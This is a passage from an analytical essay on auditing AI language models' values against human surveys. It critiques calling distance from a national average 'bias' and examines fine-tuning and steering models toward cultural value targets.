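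The researchers centred the scores before ranking the values. Many combinations of model and prompt produced rankings that correlated with the human ranking at above .80. The main exception was GPT-4 with the plain instructions, which ranked following rules first (people ranked it 16th) and caring for people close to it 18th (people ranked it first). A chatbot has rules to follow and no family, so this ranking may reflect its situation more than a failure to understand people.

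The researchers then mapped the correlations between values for each prompt, rotated the map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and added up the squared distances between matching values. A total of 0 would mean a perfect match.

| Prompt | What it added to the instructions | Distance from the human circle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Demographic | An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
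| Names | A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Persona | A short character sketch written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | One value to emphasise, such as obeying all rules and laws | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The plain prompt's poor results are weak evidence that a model's values are incoherent, because the circle comes from differences between people. If one person took the questionnaire 300 times, her answers would barely vary, and the small changes would be mostly noise, so we wouldn't expect them to form a circle. Rozen and colleagues report that the models' answers to the plain prompt also varied very little. They also found that models gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value, which is more worrying because a person with settled priorities should not do that.

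The value anchor worked because models told to answer as someone devoted to one value also adjusted their scores for the others. They scored the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower, and values further round lower still. Rozen and colleagues stress that the prompt mentioned only one value, and infer that models have a deep, implicit understanding of how human values fit together.

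That is a reasonable conclusion about what the models know, but it tells us little about what they value. An actor who understood people well could play 19 characters, each devoted to a different value, and closely reproduce Schwartz's circle without revealing his own priorities.

### DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-question version to DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.0. He expected DeepSeek, as a Chinese model, to put more weight on self-transcendence and less on self-enhancement than the two American models. He did not centre the ratings, but his statistical model included a term for each chatbot's general rating level, which partly serves the same purpose.

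All three models rated self-transcendence well above openness to change, the comparison group. The coefficient was 1.265, so the odds of a higher rating were e^1.265 ≈ 3.5 times as great. DeepSeek did not stand out here, contrary to Segerer's prediction. It rated self-enhancement lower than the other two models did, with a coefficient of −2.08, so its odds of a higher rating were about an eighth of theirs. But the 95% interval runs from −5.28 to −0.096, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 1/200 to 9/10.

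Segerer interprets the gap as matching collectivist culture. DeepSeek's written explanations suggest a simpler reason, which is that it was answering as a chatbot. Asked about a person who wants to impress others, it replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also denied wanting to impress anyone, but chose "a little like me", reasoning that its developers judge its performance. The two models therefore gave different ratings despite describing themselves similarly. Segerer acknowledges that the gap may come from how DeepSeek conceives of a chatbot's role rather than from Chinese culture, and he could not separate the two with only one Chinese model.

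He also had no human sample. All three models favour benevolence and universalism, but so do most of the populations that Schwartz and Bardi studied, so without a human comparison the finding can't show a tendency specific to language models.

### What a model that doesn't fit has got wrong

A market research firm might use a model to simulate survey respondents. If the simulated people strongly value both novelty and tradition far more often than real people do, the firm will get wrong answers. In this case, the model's distance from the human circle measures a real fault.

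Schwartz's reasons for expecting values to conflict do not apply in the same way to a model that speaks as itself. He derives the conflicts from the needs of human bodies and groups, and from the fact that one action can rarely serve opposite goals. A chatbot has no body to protect and no career that could conflict with caring for friends. It can help one user plan a religious festival while helping another plan a year of travel, so endorsing both tradition and stimulation is not necessarily a contradiction.

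A model faces the conflict between values when a single user has to choose between them. Someone deciding whether to leave the family business for a job abroad needs advice that recognises what they would give up either way. If a model praises loyalty and adventure equally and never mentions that this person can't have both, its advice is mistaken. An auditor can find that mistake by reading the advice, but could miss it by looking only at the model's questionnaire answers, even if those answers fit Schwartz's circle perfectly.

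## Calling a model biased because it differs from a population

Auditors who use value taxonomies usually measure the distance between a model's scores and those of some human population, and many call this distance bias. The best-known example is a study of five GPT models that Tao and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. Later researchers have largely confirmed that models lean the way Tao and colleagues reported. Calling that lean a bias requires several further assumptions, some much easier to defend than others.

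### Five GPT models among 107 countries

OpenAI released the five models between May 2020 and May 2024, starting with GPT-3 and ending with GPT-4o. Tao and colleagues asked each model the ten cultural-map questions and told it to answer as "an average human being", "a typical person" or something similar. They averaged the results over ten such wordings, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew after they had tried only one. They then defined a model's cultural bias towards a country as the straight-line distance between their two points on the map:

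d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands (0.21) and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24). Jordan was farthest from each of the four newer models. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed on the vertical axis. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, and the other two as close to the global average.

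They also tested a remedy they call cultural prompting. They told each model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country, and repeated this for all 107 countries.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
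| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Asking GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian cut its distance from Jordan on this map from 4.10 to 0.36. But the same kind of prompt raised its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. A short distance between a model's ordinary answers and a country's is therefore not evidence that the model can answer accurately as someone from that country.

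Naming the country helps newer models more. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 countries. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer, rather than asking it to play one person. Naming the country cut the average distance by 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. The two studies' maps have different scales, so only the proportions are comparable, and some of the improvement may come from the better question rather than the newer models.

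Other researchers omit some of these details when they cite the study. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the five models resembled the English-speaking world and Protestant Europe whichever culture the prompt named, and that all of them fell well within the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map. Both statements conflict with the original article, which found that cultural prompting helped for most countries and that the models differed on the secular axis. The later paper's title also calls the distance between the models and the survey averages a misalignment, which implies that the models should match those averages.

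### From distance to bias

Tao and colleagues are free to define bias as distance, and under that definition their models are biased as soon as the distance is above zero. But they also want readers to worry about the result and do something about it. That takes a longer argument:

1. The coordinates measure the model's values.
2. The chosen population is the right one to compare the model with.
3. The distance gives each difference its proper weight.
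4. The model would be better if it were closer to that population.

Without these premises, "biased" means only "different", and every population on the map is also biased in that sense. Finland's average, for example, is far from Jordan's.

Tao and colleagues sometimes seem to rely on a different argument. They point out that the models are closer to some countries than to others, and take this to suggest a bias in favour of the closer ones. But a single point can't be equally far from 107 countries scattered across a map, so any model that gives one set of answers will be closer to some than to others.

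They compare their method with earlier research by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that a language model placed "man" closer to "computer programmer" and "woman" closer to "homemaker". In that case the obvious fair result is for each occupation to be equally close to both words, but no point on the cultural map is obviously fair in the same way.

The centre of a group of countries gives a rough idea of how small a model's average distance from them could get. Daryani and colleagues report that countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of their map. When they named no country, their four models were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from the countries. A model at the centre would still have been about 0.40 away on average, so at least 65% of each model's measured distance comes from differences between countries. An auditor who reports 0.62 without that comparison makes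 the model look much further off than it is.

### Do the coordinates measure the model's values?

A model told to answer as an average human being may be estimating other people's values instead of giving its own, and the scores don't show which. If it is estimating, its answers are factual predictions, and the world average is the right comparison. GPT-4o's resemblance to Finland would then be a mistake about humanity, like overestimating the world's average income. If it is giving its own answers, they may express its values, but they aren't predictions about the average human, so differing from the world average doesn't make them wrong. The auditor needs to know which the model did before choosing a baseline.

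Nguyen and Ahmad raise a more basic doubt about whether the coordinates are reliable at all. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of their 117 model-question pairs. But the "signal" in their noise-to-signal ratio is only how much the twelve models differ from one another, not how much countries differ.

That makes the ratio useful for checking whether an auditor can tell two models apart, but a poor test of whether a model differs from Jordan. Suppose all twelve models rate the justifiability of homosexuality at about 9 out of 10, with a standard deviation between models of 0.2 and noise of 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, so the question fails. Yet if a country's average is 2, every model is about 7 points away from it, more than twenty times the noise. The question fails because the models agree, which is what someone looking for a shared lean wants to find.

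The ratio can also be too lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a passing ratio of 0.57 on the real homosexuality question because the other models' answers varied so much. But its answers to 25 of 29 alternative wordings differed from its answer to the standard wording.

Adding the noise from repeated runs to the noise from rewording also overstates the total if the two are independent, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. For GPT-4o on abortion, adding them gives a ratio of (1.03 + 0.98)/1.46 ≈ 1.38. The usual formula for independent errors gives √(1.03² + 0.98²)/1.46 ≈ 0.97, just under the threshold. So 49 is a cautious count, and some of those pairs would pass a more ordinary test.

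Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They then changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full text of the answer. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who had listed the options in the opposite order could have concluded that the model resembled a different country.

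Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few measurements are enough to describe a culture. They grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer. With only a few dimensions, they did hardly better than chance on both human and model data. If this holds more generally, a model's resemblance to Finns on the ten map questions is weak evidence that it resembles them on anything else.

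Khan and colleagues re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. They reproduced a ranking of countries when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They conclude that the forced choice largely produced the ranking. That is plausible, but a model that has learned to sound impartial would also pick the neutral option, even if it leaned one way when forced to act. The two results describe the model in different situations, and it isn't clear that either shows its real preferences.

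Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". The size of the effects supports this. GPT-4o was 4.10 units from Jordan, while changing the tone shifted a model by at most 2.4 units, and that was in a much weaker model. Nguyen and Ahmad also found that both the friendly and the combative tone tended to push models further towards self-expression, so neutral wording doesn't explain why models lean that way.

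Their replication is fairly loose confirmation, though. The average position of the ten models they could place was only 0.39 units from the position they took from Tao and colleagues, but the models' horizontal positions ranged from 0.88 for Gemma2-2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini. That 5.17-unit range is wider than the gap between GPT-4o and Jordan. All ten landed in the self-expression half of the map, but that half is not the same as the West. Tao and colleagues put Uruguay about 1.57 units from GPT-4o, close enough that Uruguay must be in that half too.

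Some models don't resemble any country. Nguyen and Ahmad don't give the range of country positions, but three of their models almost certainly fall outside it. GPT-4o-mini is 2.7 units to the right of their reference position for GPT-4o, which was already among the Nordic countries at the self-expression end. Two small Qwen models have vertical positions of 3.77 and 3.96, so the researchers marked them at the edge of the chart, which stops at 2.6.

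A country's average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone there gives the same extreme answer, but a model can give that answer every time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 whenever they answered the question. If Sweden is the closest country to such a model, an auditor who calls the model Swedish would be describing both the model and Swedes inaccurately.

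Khan and colleagues found a similar gap even after telling models which country to represent. With one prompt, models were on average 6.14 times as far from people as people in different countries were from each other. A computer-optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94. The measure may be a little unfair, because it compares a model's choice of one option with country averages, which are seldom extreme. Daryani and colleagues avoided this by asking for a distribution of answers, and their models came much closer to people.

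An auditor can also get no position from a model. AceGPT-7B, the only model in Nguyen and Ahmad's study built for Arabic speakers, refused to rate its national pride under all 30 prompts, so the study couldn't show whether training a model on Arabic text moves its position towards those of Arab countries.

The coordinates support the claim that most models lean towards self-expression *when they answer this survey*, but not the claim that a particular model has the values of a particular country. Tao and colleagues also warn that although people's survey answers have some connection with how they behave, nobody should assume that a model's answers have the same connection with its ordinary conversations with users.

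### Which population is the right one?

In this invented example, three chatbots have positions on a simplified cultural map. Model A is at (2, 0), Model B at (0, 3) and Model C at (−1, 2). The world average is at (0, 0). The chatbots' users live in a country at (−2, 1), and the company that makes the chatbots is based in a country at (3, 1).

| Model | Distance from world average | Distance from users' country | Distance from developer's country | Distance from world average, vertical axis at half weight |
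|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 4.12 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.00 | 2.83 | 3.61 | 1.50 |
| C | 2.24 | 1.41 | 4.12 | 1.41 |

With the same answers, Model A is the least biased of the three if the auditor compares it with the world average, and the most biased if the auditor compares it with the users' country. Whoever chooses the comparison population therefore decides which company gets favorable coverage.

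Each baseline suits a different purpose. A research firm that wants a model to predict what people in general think should compare it with the world. For a chatbot that writes emails in its users' names, the users' own country is more relevant. Tao and colleagues worry that, in this case, a model that leans towards self-expression may make users sound more trusting or more supportive of gender equality than they are. When the baseline is the developer's country, people usually object to closeness. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), for example, are concerned that models reflect American values instead of local ones. An auditor with that concern would read Model A's 1.41 in the fourth column as the worst result of the three.

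The "world average" also has more than one meaning. If four countries at x = 2 have 10 million people each and a fifth at x = −1 has 360 million, the average of the countries is 1.4, but the average of the people is −0.7, on the opposite side of the map. When Tao and colleagues average a model's distance over 107 countries, Andorra, with fewer than 100,000 people, counts as much as India. That may be reasonable if the aim is to treat cultures equally, but it gives each person in Andorra far more weight than each person in India.

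A baseline also depends on when its surveys were done. Tao and colleagues averaged each country's results from surveys between 2005 and 2022, so a perfectly up-to-date model would appear inaccurate for a country whose values changed quickly. Daryani and colleagues found that their models' answers lagged behind the latest surveys. When the prompt didn't mention a year, the answers about each country best matched a survey that was, on average, between 4.5 years (for Gemini) and 7 years (for Claude) older than the latest one. Part of what looks like a cultural gap may therefore be outdated information.

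Some researchers use social groups as the baseline, because national averages hide most of the variation between people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) put 53 questions from the European Social Survey to models and compared their answers with those of individuals from different countries and social backgrounds. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped human respondents by gender, education, class and age, but it rejects comparisons with survey statistics altogether as a way to assess cultural alignment. A less drastic conclusion is that auditors should name the population in the finding, as in "further from the average Jordanian than from the average Finn", and explain why they chose it.

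### How should the differences count?

The last column of the table uses the same world average as the first, but counts vertical differences at half their size. The general formula is

d = √((Δx)² + (wΔy)²),

where w is the weight of the vertical axis. At w = 1, Model A is closest to the world average. At w = 0.5 it is the furthest away, and C is the closest. If the auditor lowers the weight to 0.25, B takes the lead with 0.75. An auditor who cares mainly about tolerance and trust might prefer a low weight, while one who cares mainly about religion and authority would want a high one.

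A researcher who uses the ordinary formula picks w = 1, usually without discussing it. The units on the published map come from the constants 1.81 and 1.61, which stretch the horizontal axis about 12% more than the vertical one. These constants put scores on a familiar scale, and no one chose them by asking whether a unit of self-expression matters as much as a unit of secularism.

Researchers also set weights by how they count questions. Daryani and colleagues replaced the statistical weights with a simple average of each axis's components. They split the question about what children should learn into four components (independence, determination, faith and obedience), for a total of thirteen instead of ten. Views on raising children now make up four of the eight components on the vertical axis, compared with one of five indicators in the original map. They had a good reason to simplify,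 since they could apply the same rule to people and models. But a model with unusual views about obedience would look further from a country on their map than on the original one, relative to everything else.

Straight-line distance has another property that makes it an odd measure of bias. In statistics, bias is a tendency to miss in one direction, so errors that point in different directions can cancel out. Distances never cancel, because they are never negative. If a model's true position is exactly the same as a country's, but random error with a standard deviation of 1 affects each coordinate, the average measured distance will be

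√(π/2) ≈ 1.25.

The model would look biased even though it has no lean at all. Averaging over many wordings shrinks this error, but doesn't remove it.

In the newer results, Gemini 3.6 Flash was on average 0.153 units from each country's latest position when the country was named. But its average signed error on the horizontal axis, counting misses towards survival as negative and misses towards self-expression as positive, was 0.000 because the two cancelled out. On the vertical axis, its average signed error was 0.047 in the traditional direction. Most of the distance therefore came from errors with no consistent direction, which are a reason to distrust the model's placement of a particular country but not to accuse it of favouring the West.

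A small distance between a model's scores and a country's doesn't always show that the model represents that country well. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* reports that when models answered for different countries, their scores on Hofstede's dimensions were very close together and near the middle of almost every scale. A country that really is in the middle will then seem well represented, even though the model gave much the same answers for every country. The paper concludes that distance from a country's scores is not enough alone, and proposes a measure that also considers how far the model's answers depart from the global average. This is a sensible fix, and any auditor can do a cruder version by checking whether a model gives different answers for countries that differ.

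### Would a closer match be better?

Tao and colleagues give their reason for caring about the distances in the article's significance statement, where they write that cultural alignment matters for distributing the benefits of generative AI evenly across the world's societies. This reason combines a value judgment about fairness with a prediction that people benefit more from a model that shares their society's average values. Few readers will object to the value judgment, but the prediction is harder to assess because the study measured survey answers and not whether anybody benefited.

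For some uses, a model that matches a population's values probably does serve its members better. A Jordanian who asks for help with a letter to her grandfather may well be better off with a model that understands what he would find respectful. It is less clear that she is better off with a model that is as suspicious of strangers, or as opposed to homosexuality, as the average person in her country.

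In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) examined what harm might come from moving away from Western values. They gave World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen and measured how closely the answers matched those of WEIRD countries. They also had language models check every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated a charter. Some models agreed, for example, that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

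The percentages are weak evidence. The automatic grading was right 91% of the time in manual checks, so its error rate was larger than the difference it was supposed to detect. Three of the five models under test also served as graders. BLOOM and Qwen differ from the GPT models in many ways besides their distance from the West, including how their developers trained them. Using three regional charters is a strength because it answers the complaint that human rights are only a Western standard.

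The example about husbands is more persuasive than the statistics. Suppose most people in a country agree with the statement about husbands. A model that disagrees is further from the national average on that question, and anyone who thinks every such distance is a fault must say that the model would improve by agreeing. Most auditors would make an exception here, but to do so they need a standard other than the survey. They then can't judge from the distance alone whether the model has done anything wrong.

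### Reporting a distance without blame

Researchers can still measure these differences. Johnson suggests reading the cultural map as a field of relations rather than a ranking, so that a short distance means only that two sets of answers are similar. On that reading, "GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's average and 4.10 from Jordan's" is a plain description that people can accept even if they disagree about what a model's values should be.

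People with different values can all use the finding that models lean towards self-expression. A campaigner for gay rights might be pleased, a conservative school board might decide not to buy a model, and a company that planned to describe its chatbot as culturally neutral would have to reconsider. Each of them supplies their own view of what would be good.

The finding is particularly useful because it has appeared under such different conditions. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told five open-weight models to answer as members of 234 occupations. Accountants and security analysts came out as more secular, pastors as more traditional, and police officers and judges as less self-expressive than designers or therapists. But most answers stayed near Protestant Europe on the map, and few came near the centre of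 the African-Islamic group of countries. The researchers used ChatGPT to compile the list of occupations and don't claim that real accountants have these values, but neither limitation matters much for showing that the lean persists across roles.

Tao and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for this persistent pattern: English prompts, lopsided training data and the values of an American development team. The developer's nationality can't fully explain it, since Nguyen and Ahmad found that three Chinese Qwen models also leaned towards self-expression. *Faithful or evasive?* cites a comparison of Chinese and American models in which how companies had trained the models to behave explained the groupings better than the companies' nationality did.

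The language of the questions may affect the results. Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries that asking in the local language doesn't make answers match local surveys, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that language can steer models significantly towards a country's opinions. Nguyen and Ahmad used only English, so their replication can't separate the effect of language from other factors.

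The evidence about the data is better. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models reproduced attitudes to health more accurately for internet users, for people with higher incomes and more education, and for countries where more people are online. This would be expected if models learn mostly from text that such people write. The finding also gives a practical reason to look at distances, because a health agency that used a model to gauge public opinion would get the least accurate picture of the people it most needs to reach.

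The health agency's problem doesn't depend on any theory about what values a model should have. The question of what Thais think about abortion has a right answer, at least as far as the surveys are accurate. A model that gets such questions wrong in the same direction for country after country is biased in the ordinary statistical sense.

By this stricter test, some current models are biased. When Daryani and colleagues asked four models about named countries, Gemini showed no lean on the self-expression axis, but the other three placed countries further towards self-expression than the surveys did. The average error was 0.043 units for Claude, 0.085 for GPT-5.5 and 0.118 for Qwen. These errors are small on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre, and the largest was from the only Chinese model of the four.

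## Using a value taxonomy as a training target

A developer who learns that a model's answers are far from those of people in a given country can try to close the gap. The country's scores then become an alignment target, and the choices built into the taxonomy begin to shape the model's behavior. Researchers have tried this with the World Values Survey, the axes of the cultural map and Schwartz's values. They usually moved the scores, but often changed other things too.

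### Training on survey answers

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The researchers described 63 types of person to each model, by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. For each type, they asked the model 100 times how important God was in that person's life, from 1 to 10. They measured the gap from the World Values Survey as

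W = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F₉ − G₉|)/9,

where F_k is the share of real people of that type who answered k or lower, and G_k is the same share of the model's answers. W is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10.

The researchers then trained each model on how the five types of people it matched worst had answered other questions, none about religion. For the Polish model Bielik-11B, all five types were American. After less than 15 minutes of training on 1,180 examples, its gaps for these Americans shrank by 17% on average.

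The same training widened the gaps for 20 of the 23 Chinese types, by 50% on average, and narrowed them for 20 of the 23 Slovak types. Bielik had apparently learned to give higher ratings for everyone. Higher ratings fit Americans and Slovaks, who average 6.7 and 6.4 on this question, but not Chinese people, who average 2.8. Before training, Bielik's five worst matches were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people. The average change across the untargeted types was too small to be statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed these shifts. The second model, a smaller Chinese one called Qwen3-4B, got worse on four of the five Chinese types the researchers had targeted.

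Each training example contained only its group's most common answer, which is an odd target for a method that aims to match a distribution. Suppose that 40% of a group answer 10, 30% answer 5 and 30% answer 1. A model that learns to always give the most common answer, 10, has a W of 0.47, while one that always answers 5 is closer to the group, with a W of 0.36, even though fewer people gave that answer.

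In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) changed models' answers by putting five example answers in the prompt, without any training. With Llama3-8B, this brought the answers closer to those of the American majority on 73% of the questions where the model had sometimes differed from it. They reduced every scale to two options, for instance by counting 1 to 5 as disagreement and 6 to 10 as agreement, and treated a model as fully aligned only if it gave the majority's answer every time. By that standard, if 51% of a country disagree with a statement, a perfectly aligned model always disagrees, and the other 49% have no influence on its answers.

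### Steering along the map's axes

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used it in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* to push three small models towards the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the cultural map. They turned the map's ten questions into 600 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change.

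For each axis, they recorded the model's activity when a dilemma came with the option from one end of the axis, and again with the option from the other end. The average difference gave them a direction v. They then added a multiple of it to the model's activity h at selected layers:

h′ = h + αv

They chose the α that brought the model closest to the target country's coordinates. To test whether they could move a model along one axis at a time, they divided its movement along the other axis by its movement along the intended one. A ratio of 0 would mean the model moved only along the intended axis. The ratios were 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding a prompt about the target country lowered Llama's ratio to 0.53, but the others' only to 0.73 and 0.74.

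An engineer who steers one of these models towards self-expression, perhaps because users find it too suspicious of strangers, will therefore also change its position on the traditional/secular-rational axis. The direction v also averages over dilemmas about different questions within the same axis, including trust and homosexuality, so an engineer who uses it to make a model more trusting should expect the model to become more accepting of homosexuality too.

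Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes also correlate across countries, with a coefficient of 0.474, so the models may have learned a real connection. But if the axes had equal spreads, that correlation would predict a vertical difference of only about 0.47 units for each horizontal unit, so the coupling looks stronger in the models than across countries. A correlation between countries also doesn't imply that a country whose people become more trusting will become less religious.

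### Training on Schwartz's values

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, fine-tuned the older model Llama-2 7B towards 154 profiles of Schwartz's ten values. They took 140 of the profiles from people in the European Social Survey and made up 14 extreme ones, such as one with power rated 6 and every other value 1. They trained each model first to produce arguments that fit its profile, then to state how far it agreed with statements about values. The resulting models matched their profiles more closely than a model that was only given the profile in its prompt.

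They were also more toxic, with an average toxicity rate of 31% on prompts that tend to provoke abusive language, compared with 17% for the original model. The training text is an unlikely cause, since an automatic classifier rated none of its more than 8,000 arguments as clearly toxic. Further training alone doesn't explain the increase either, because a version trained to summarise conversations had a rate of 18%.

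The effects of individual values were hard to guess from their names. Models with a strong emphasis on power produced more hate speech but gave less help with deception. Universalism, which includes concern for others, was associated with more harmful answers to requests about deception. When Choi and colleagues told the fine-tuned models to disregard universalism, the average harmfulness of these answers fell from 3.43 to 2.69, while an ordinary instruction to be safe lowered it only to 2.91. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) also reports that training a model on values, even positive or neutral ones, can make it less safe.

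Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, aim at individuals instead of populations. Their system scores each of the 19 values in the newer version of Schwartz's theory as

s = u × r,

where u is the user's centred rating of the value, and r is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how relevant the value is to their question. The model then emphasises the two values with the highest s. It also plays down relevant values for which u is negative, and here the centring can mislead. Suppose a woman's ratings average 5.3 out of 6, and she gives 5 to caring for the people close to her. Her u for caring is −0.3, so if she asks about a sick friend, the system may tell the model to give caring less weight, although she described a caring person as like her.

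The researchers tested the system on 152 profiles of real Americans. They used another model to rate which values each piece of advice expressed, then correlated those ratings with the user's priorities. The correlation was .13 when the system had no personal information, and adding the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity left it unchanged. It rose to .52 with the strongest method, which combined fine-tuning and prompting. This suggests that group membership is a poor substitute for asking people what they value. Human readers noticed less of a change in a separate test of the prompting method alone, rating the targeted values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale.

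The system worked least well for users who put power, achievement or wealth first, possibly because developers train models to be cautious and considerate. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe Schwartz's values as "not inherently good or bad". This describes the theory fairly, but a system that adjusts its advice to the user's values depends on the judgment that advice is better when it fits those values.

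*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers developers an "Alignment Prescription", which identifies the least resource-intensive way to change each value, from rewording a prompt to retraining the model. The term "prescription" implies that a problem has been diagnosed, but the method can only show a developer how to raise a model's score for tradition, for example, not whether the score was too low.

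### The argument for matching

Researchers rarely spell out why a model should match a population's scores, but the reasoning usually seems to be this:

1. The people in a population hold certain values.
2. A model that serves them should respect their values.
3. The taxonomy's scores represent those values.
4. So developers should train the model to match the scores.

The first premise is true of individuals but less clearly true of populations. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% rated God's importance at 10 and the rest gave ratings across the scale, so the group has no shared view for a model to respect.

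The third premise is subject to the same problems of noise and choice of baseline as audits. Converting survey questions into dilemmas adds another problem, because people's answers to a dilemma may not reflect their views on the original question. Someone might oppose elective holidays because they are awkward to schedule, whatever she thinks about God. When Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas, the two sets of answers were significantly related for only six of the ten topics, though the sample was small and some real links may have gone undetected.

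The second premise is attractive because "respect" has two meanings. A nurse can respect a patient's religious refusal of a blood transfusion by listening, explaining the risks and accepting the decision, without believing that transfusions are wrong. If respecting people's values means taking them into account, as the nurse does, the premise is very plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can take a value into account without scoring high on it. If it means sharing those values, the conclusion follows, but few people would accept the premise, since we don't usually expect doctors, translators or librarians to adopt the average opinions of the people they serve.

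The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that facts about what people prefer do not settle what an AI system ought to do, because people can want things that harm themselves or others, and can lower their hopes to fit bad circumstances. He thought the task was to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for developers to decide which morality is true and impose it. One of his candidates was the broad international agreement on human rights.

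The argument for matching works best when the model's job is to imitate. If a research firm wants to know how older Chinese people would answer a question about God, a model that answers like an American is wrong, and training it on Chinese answers is a sensible fix. The firm can do this without a view on whether God matters, whereas a company that trains a chatbot to advise people needs a view on what good advice is.

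### A hard case

Matching is hardest to defend on questions like the one about homosexuality, which people answer on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Suppose that in one country 85% of people answer 1, 5% answer 5 and 10% answer 9, for an average of 2. A company that wants its chatbot to match this country has to decide what counts as matching.

| What the company matches | The chatbot's answer |
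|---|---|
| The average | 2 every time |
| The most common answer | 1 every time |
| The majority, after reducing the scale to two options | "Not justifiable" every time |
| The whole distribution | 1 in 85% of conversations, 5 in 5% and 9 in 10% |

A chatbot that matches the average gives an answer that nobody in the country gave. One that matches the distribution expresses the minority view in some conversations, but each user sees only their own. If a gay teenager asks whether there is something wrong with him, he has about a one in ten chance of getting an answer that accepts him.

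In a survey report, an average answer of 2 describes a country's opinion, but a chatbot that tells the teenager homosexuality is almost never justifiable is making a moral judgment that the company has chosen. If the company instead leaves the chatbot answering 10, as GPT-4o did whenever it answered in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, it endorses a standard that most of the country rejects.

Refusing to answer is also a choice. If a chatbot will discuss whether it is wrong to lie, divorce or eat meat but won't discuss homosexuality, users may well conclude that the subject is shameful. Researchers also have to choose whether to include such questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* considered using the questions on homosexuality and abortion, but chose the one about God partly because models were less likely to refuse it. That is reasonable for a first experiment, but it leaves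 the method untested on the questions where matching is most controversial.

The company could have the chatbot report the survey's finding that most people in the country disapprove and some do not. This is a good answer to someone who asks what people think, but it doesn't help the chatbot decide whether to write a toast for two men's wedding, or how to reply to a father who wants to "cure" his son.

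An engineer might try to avoid the problem by leaving this answer at 10 and training the other answers until the chatbot reaches the country's position on the map. If the standard deviation is 3, the chatbot is 8/3 ≈ 2.67 standard deviations above the country on homosexuality. With the invented weight of 0.3 from the earlier example, that puts it 1.81 × 0.3 × 2.67 ≈ 1.45 units too far right. If happiness and trust have the same weight, the engineer can cancel this and match the horizontal coordinate exactly by making the chatbot 1.33 standard deviations less happy and 1.33 less trusting than the people it is supposed to represent.

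### Relativist, rights-based and pluralist answers

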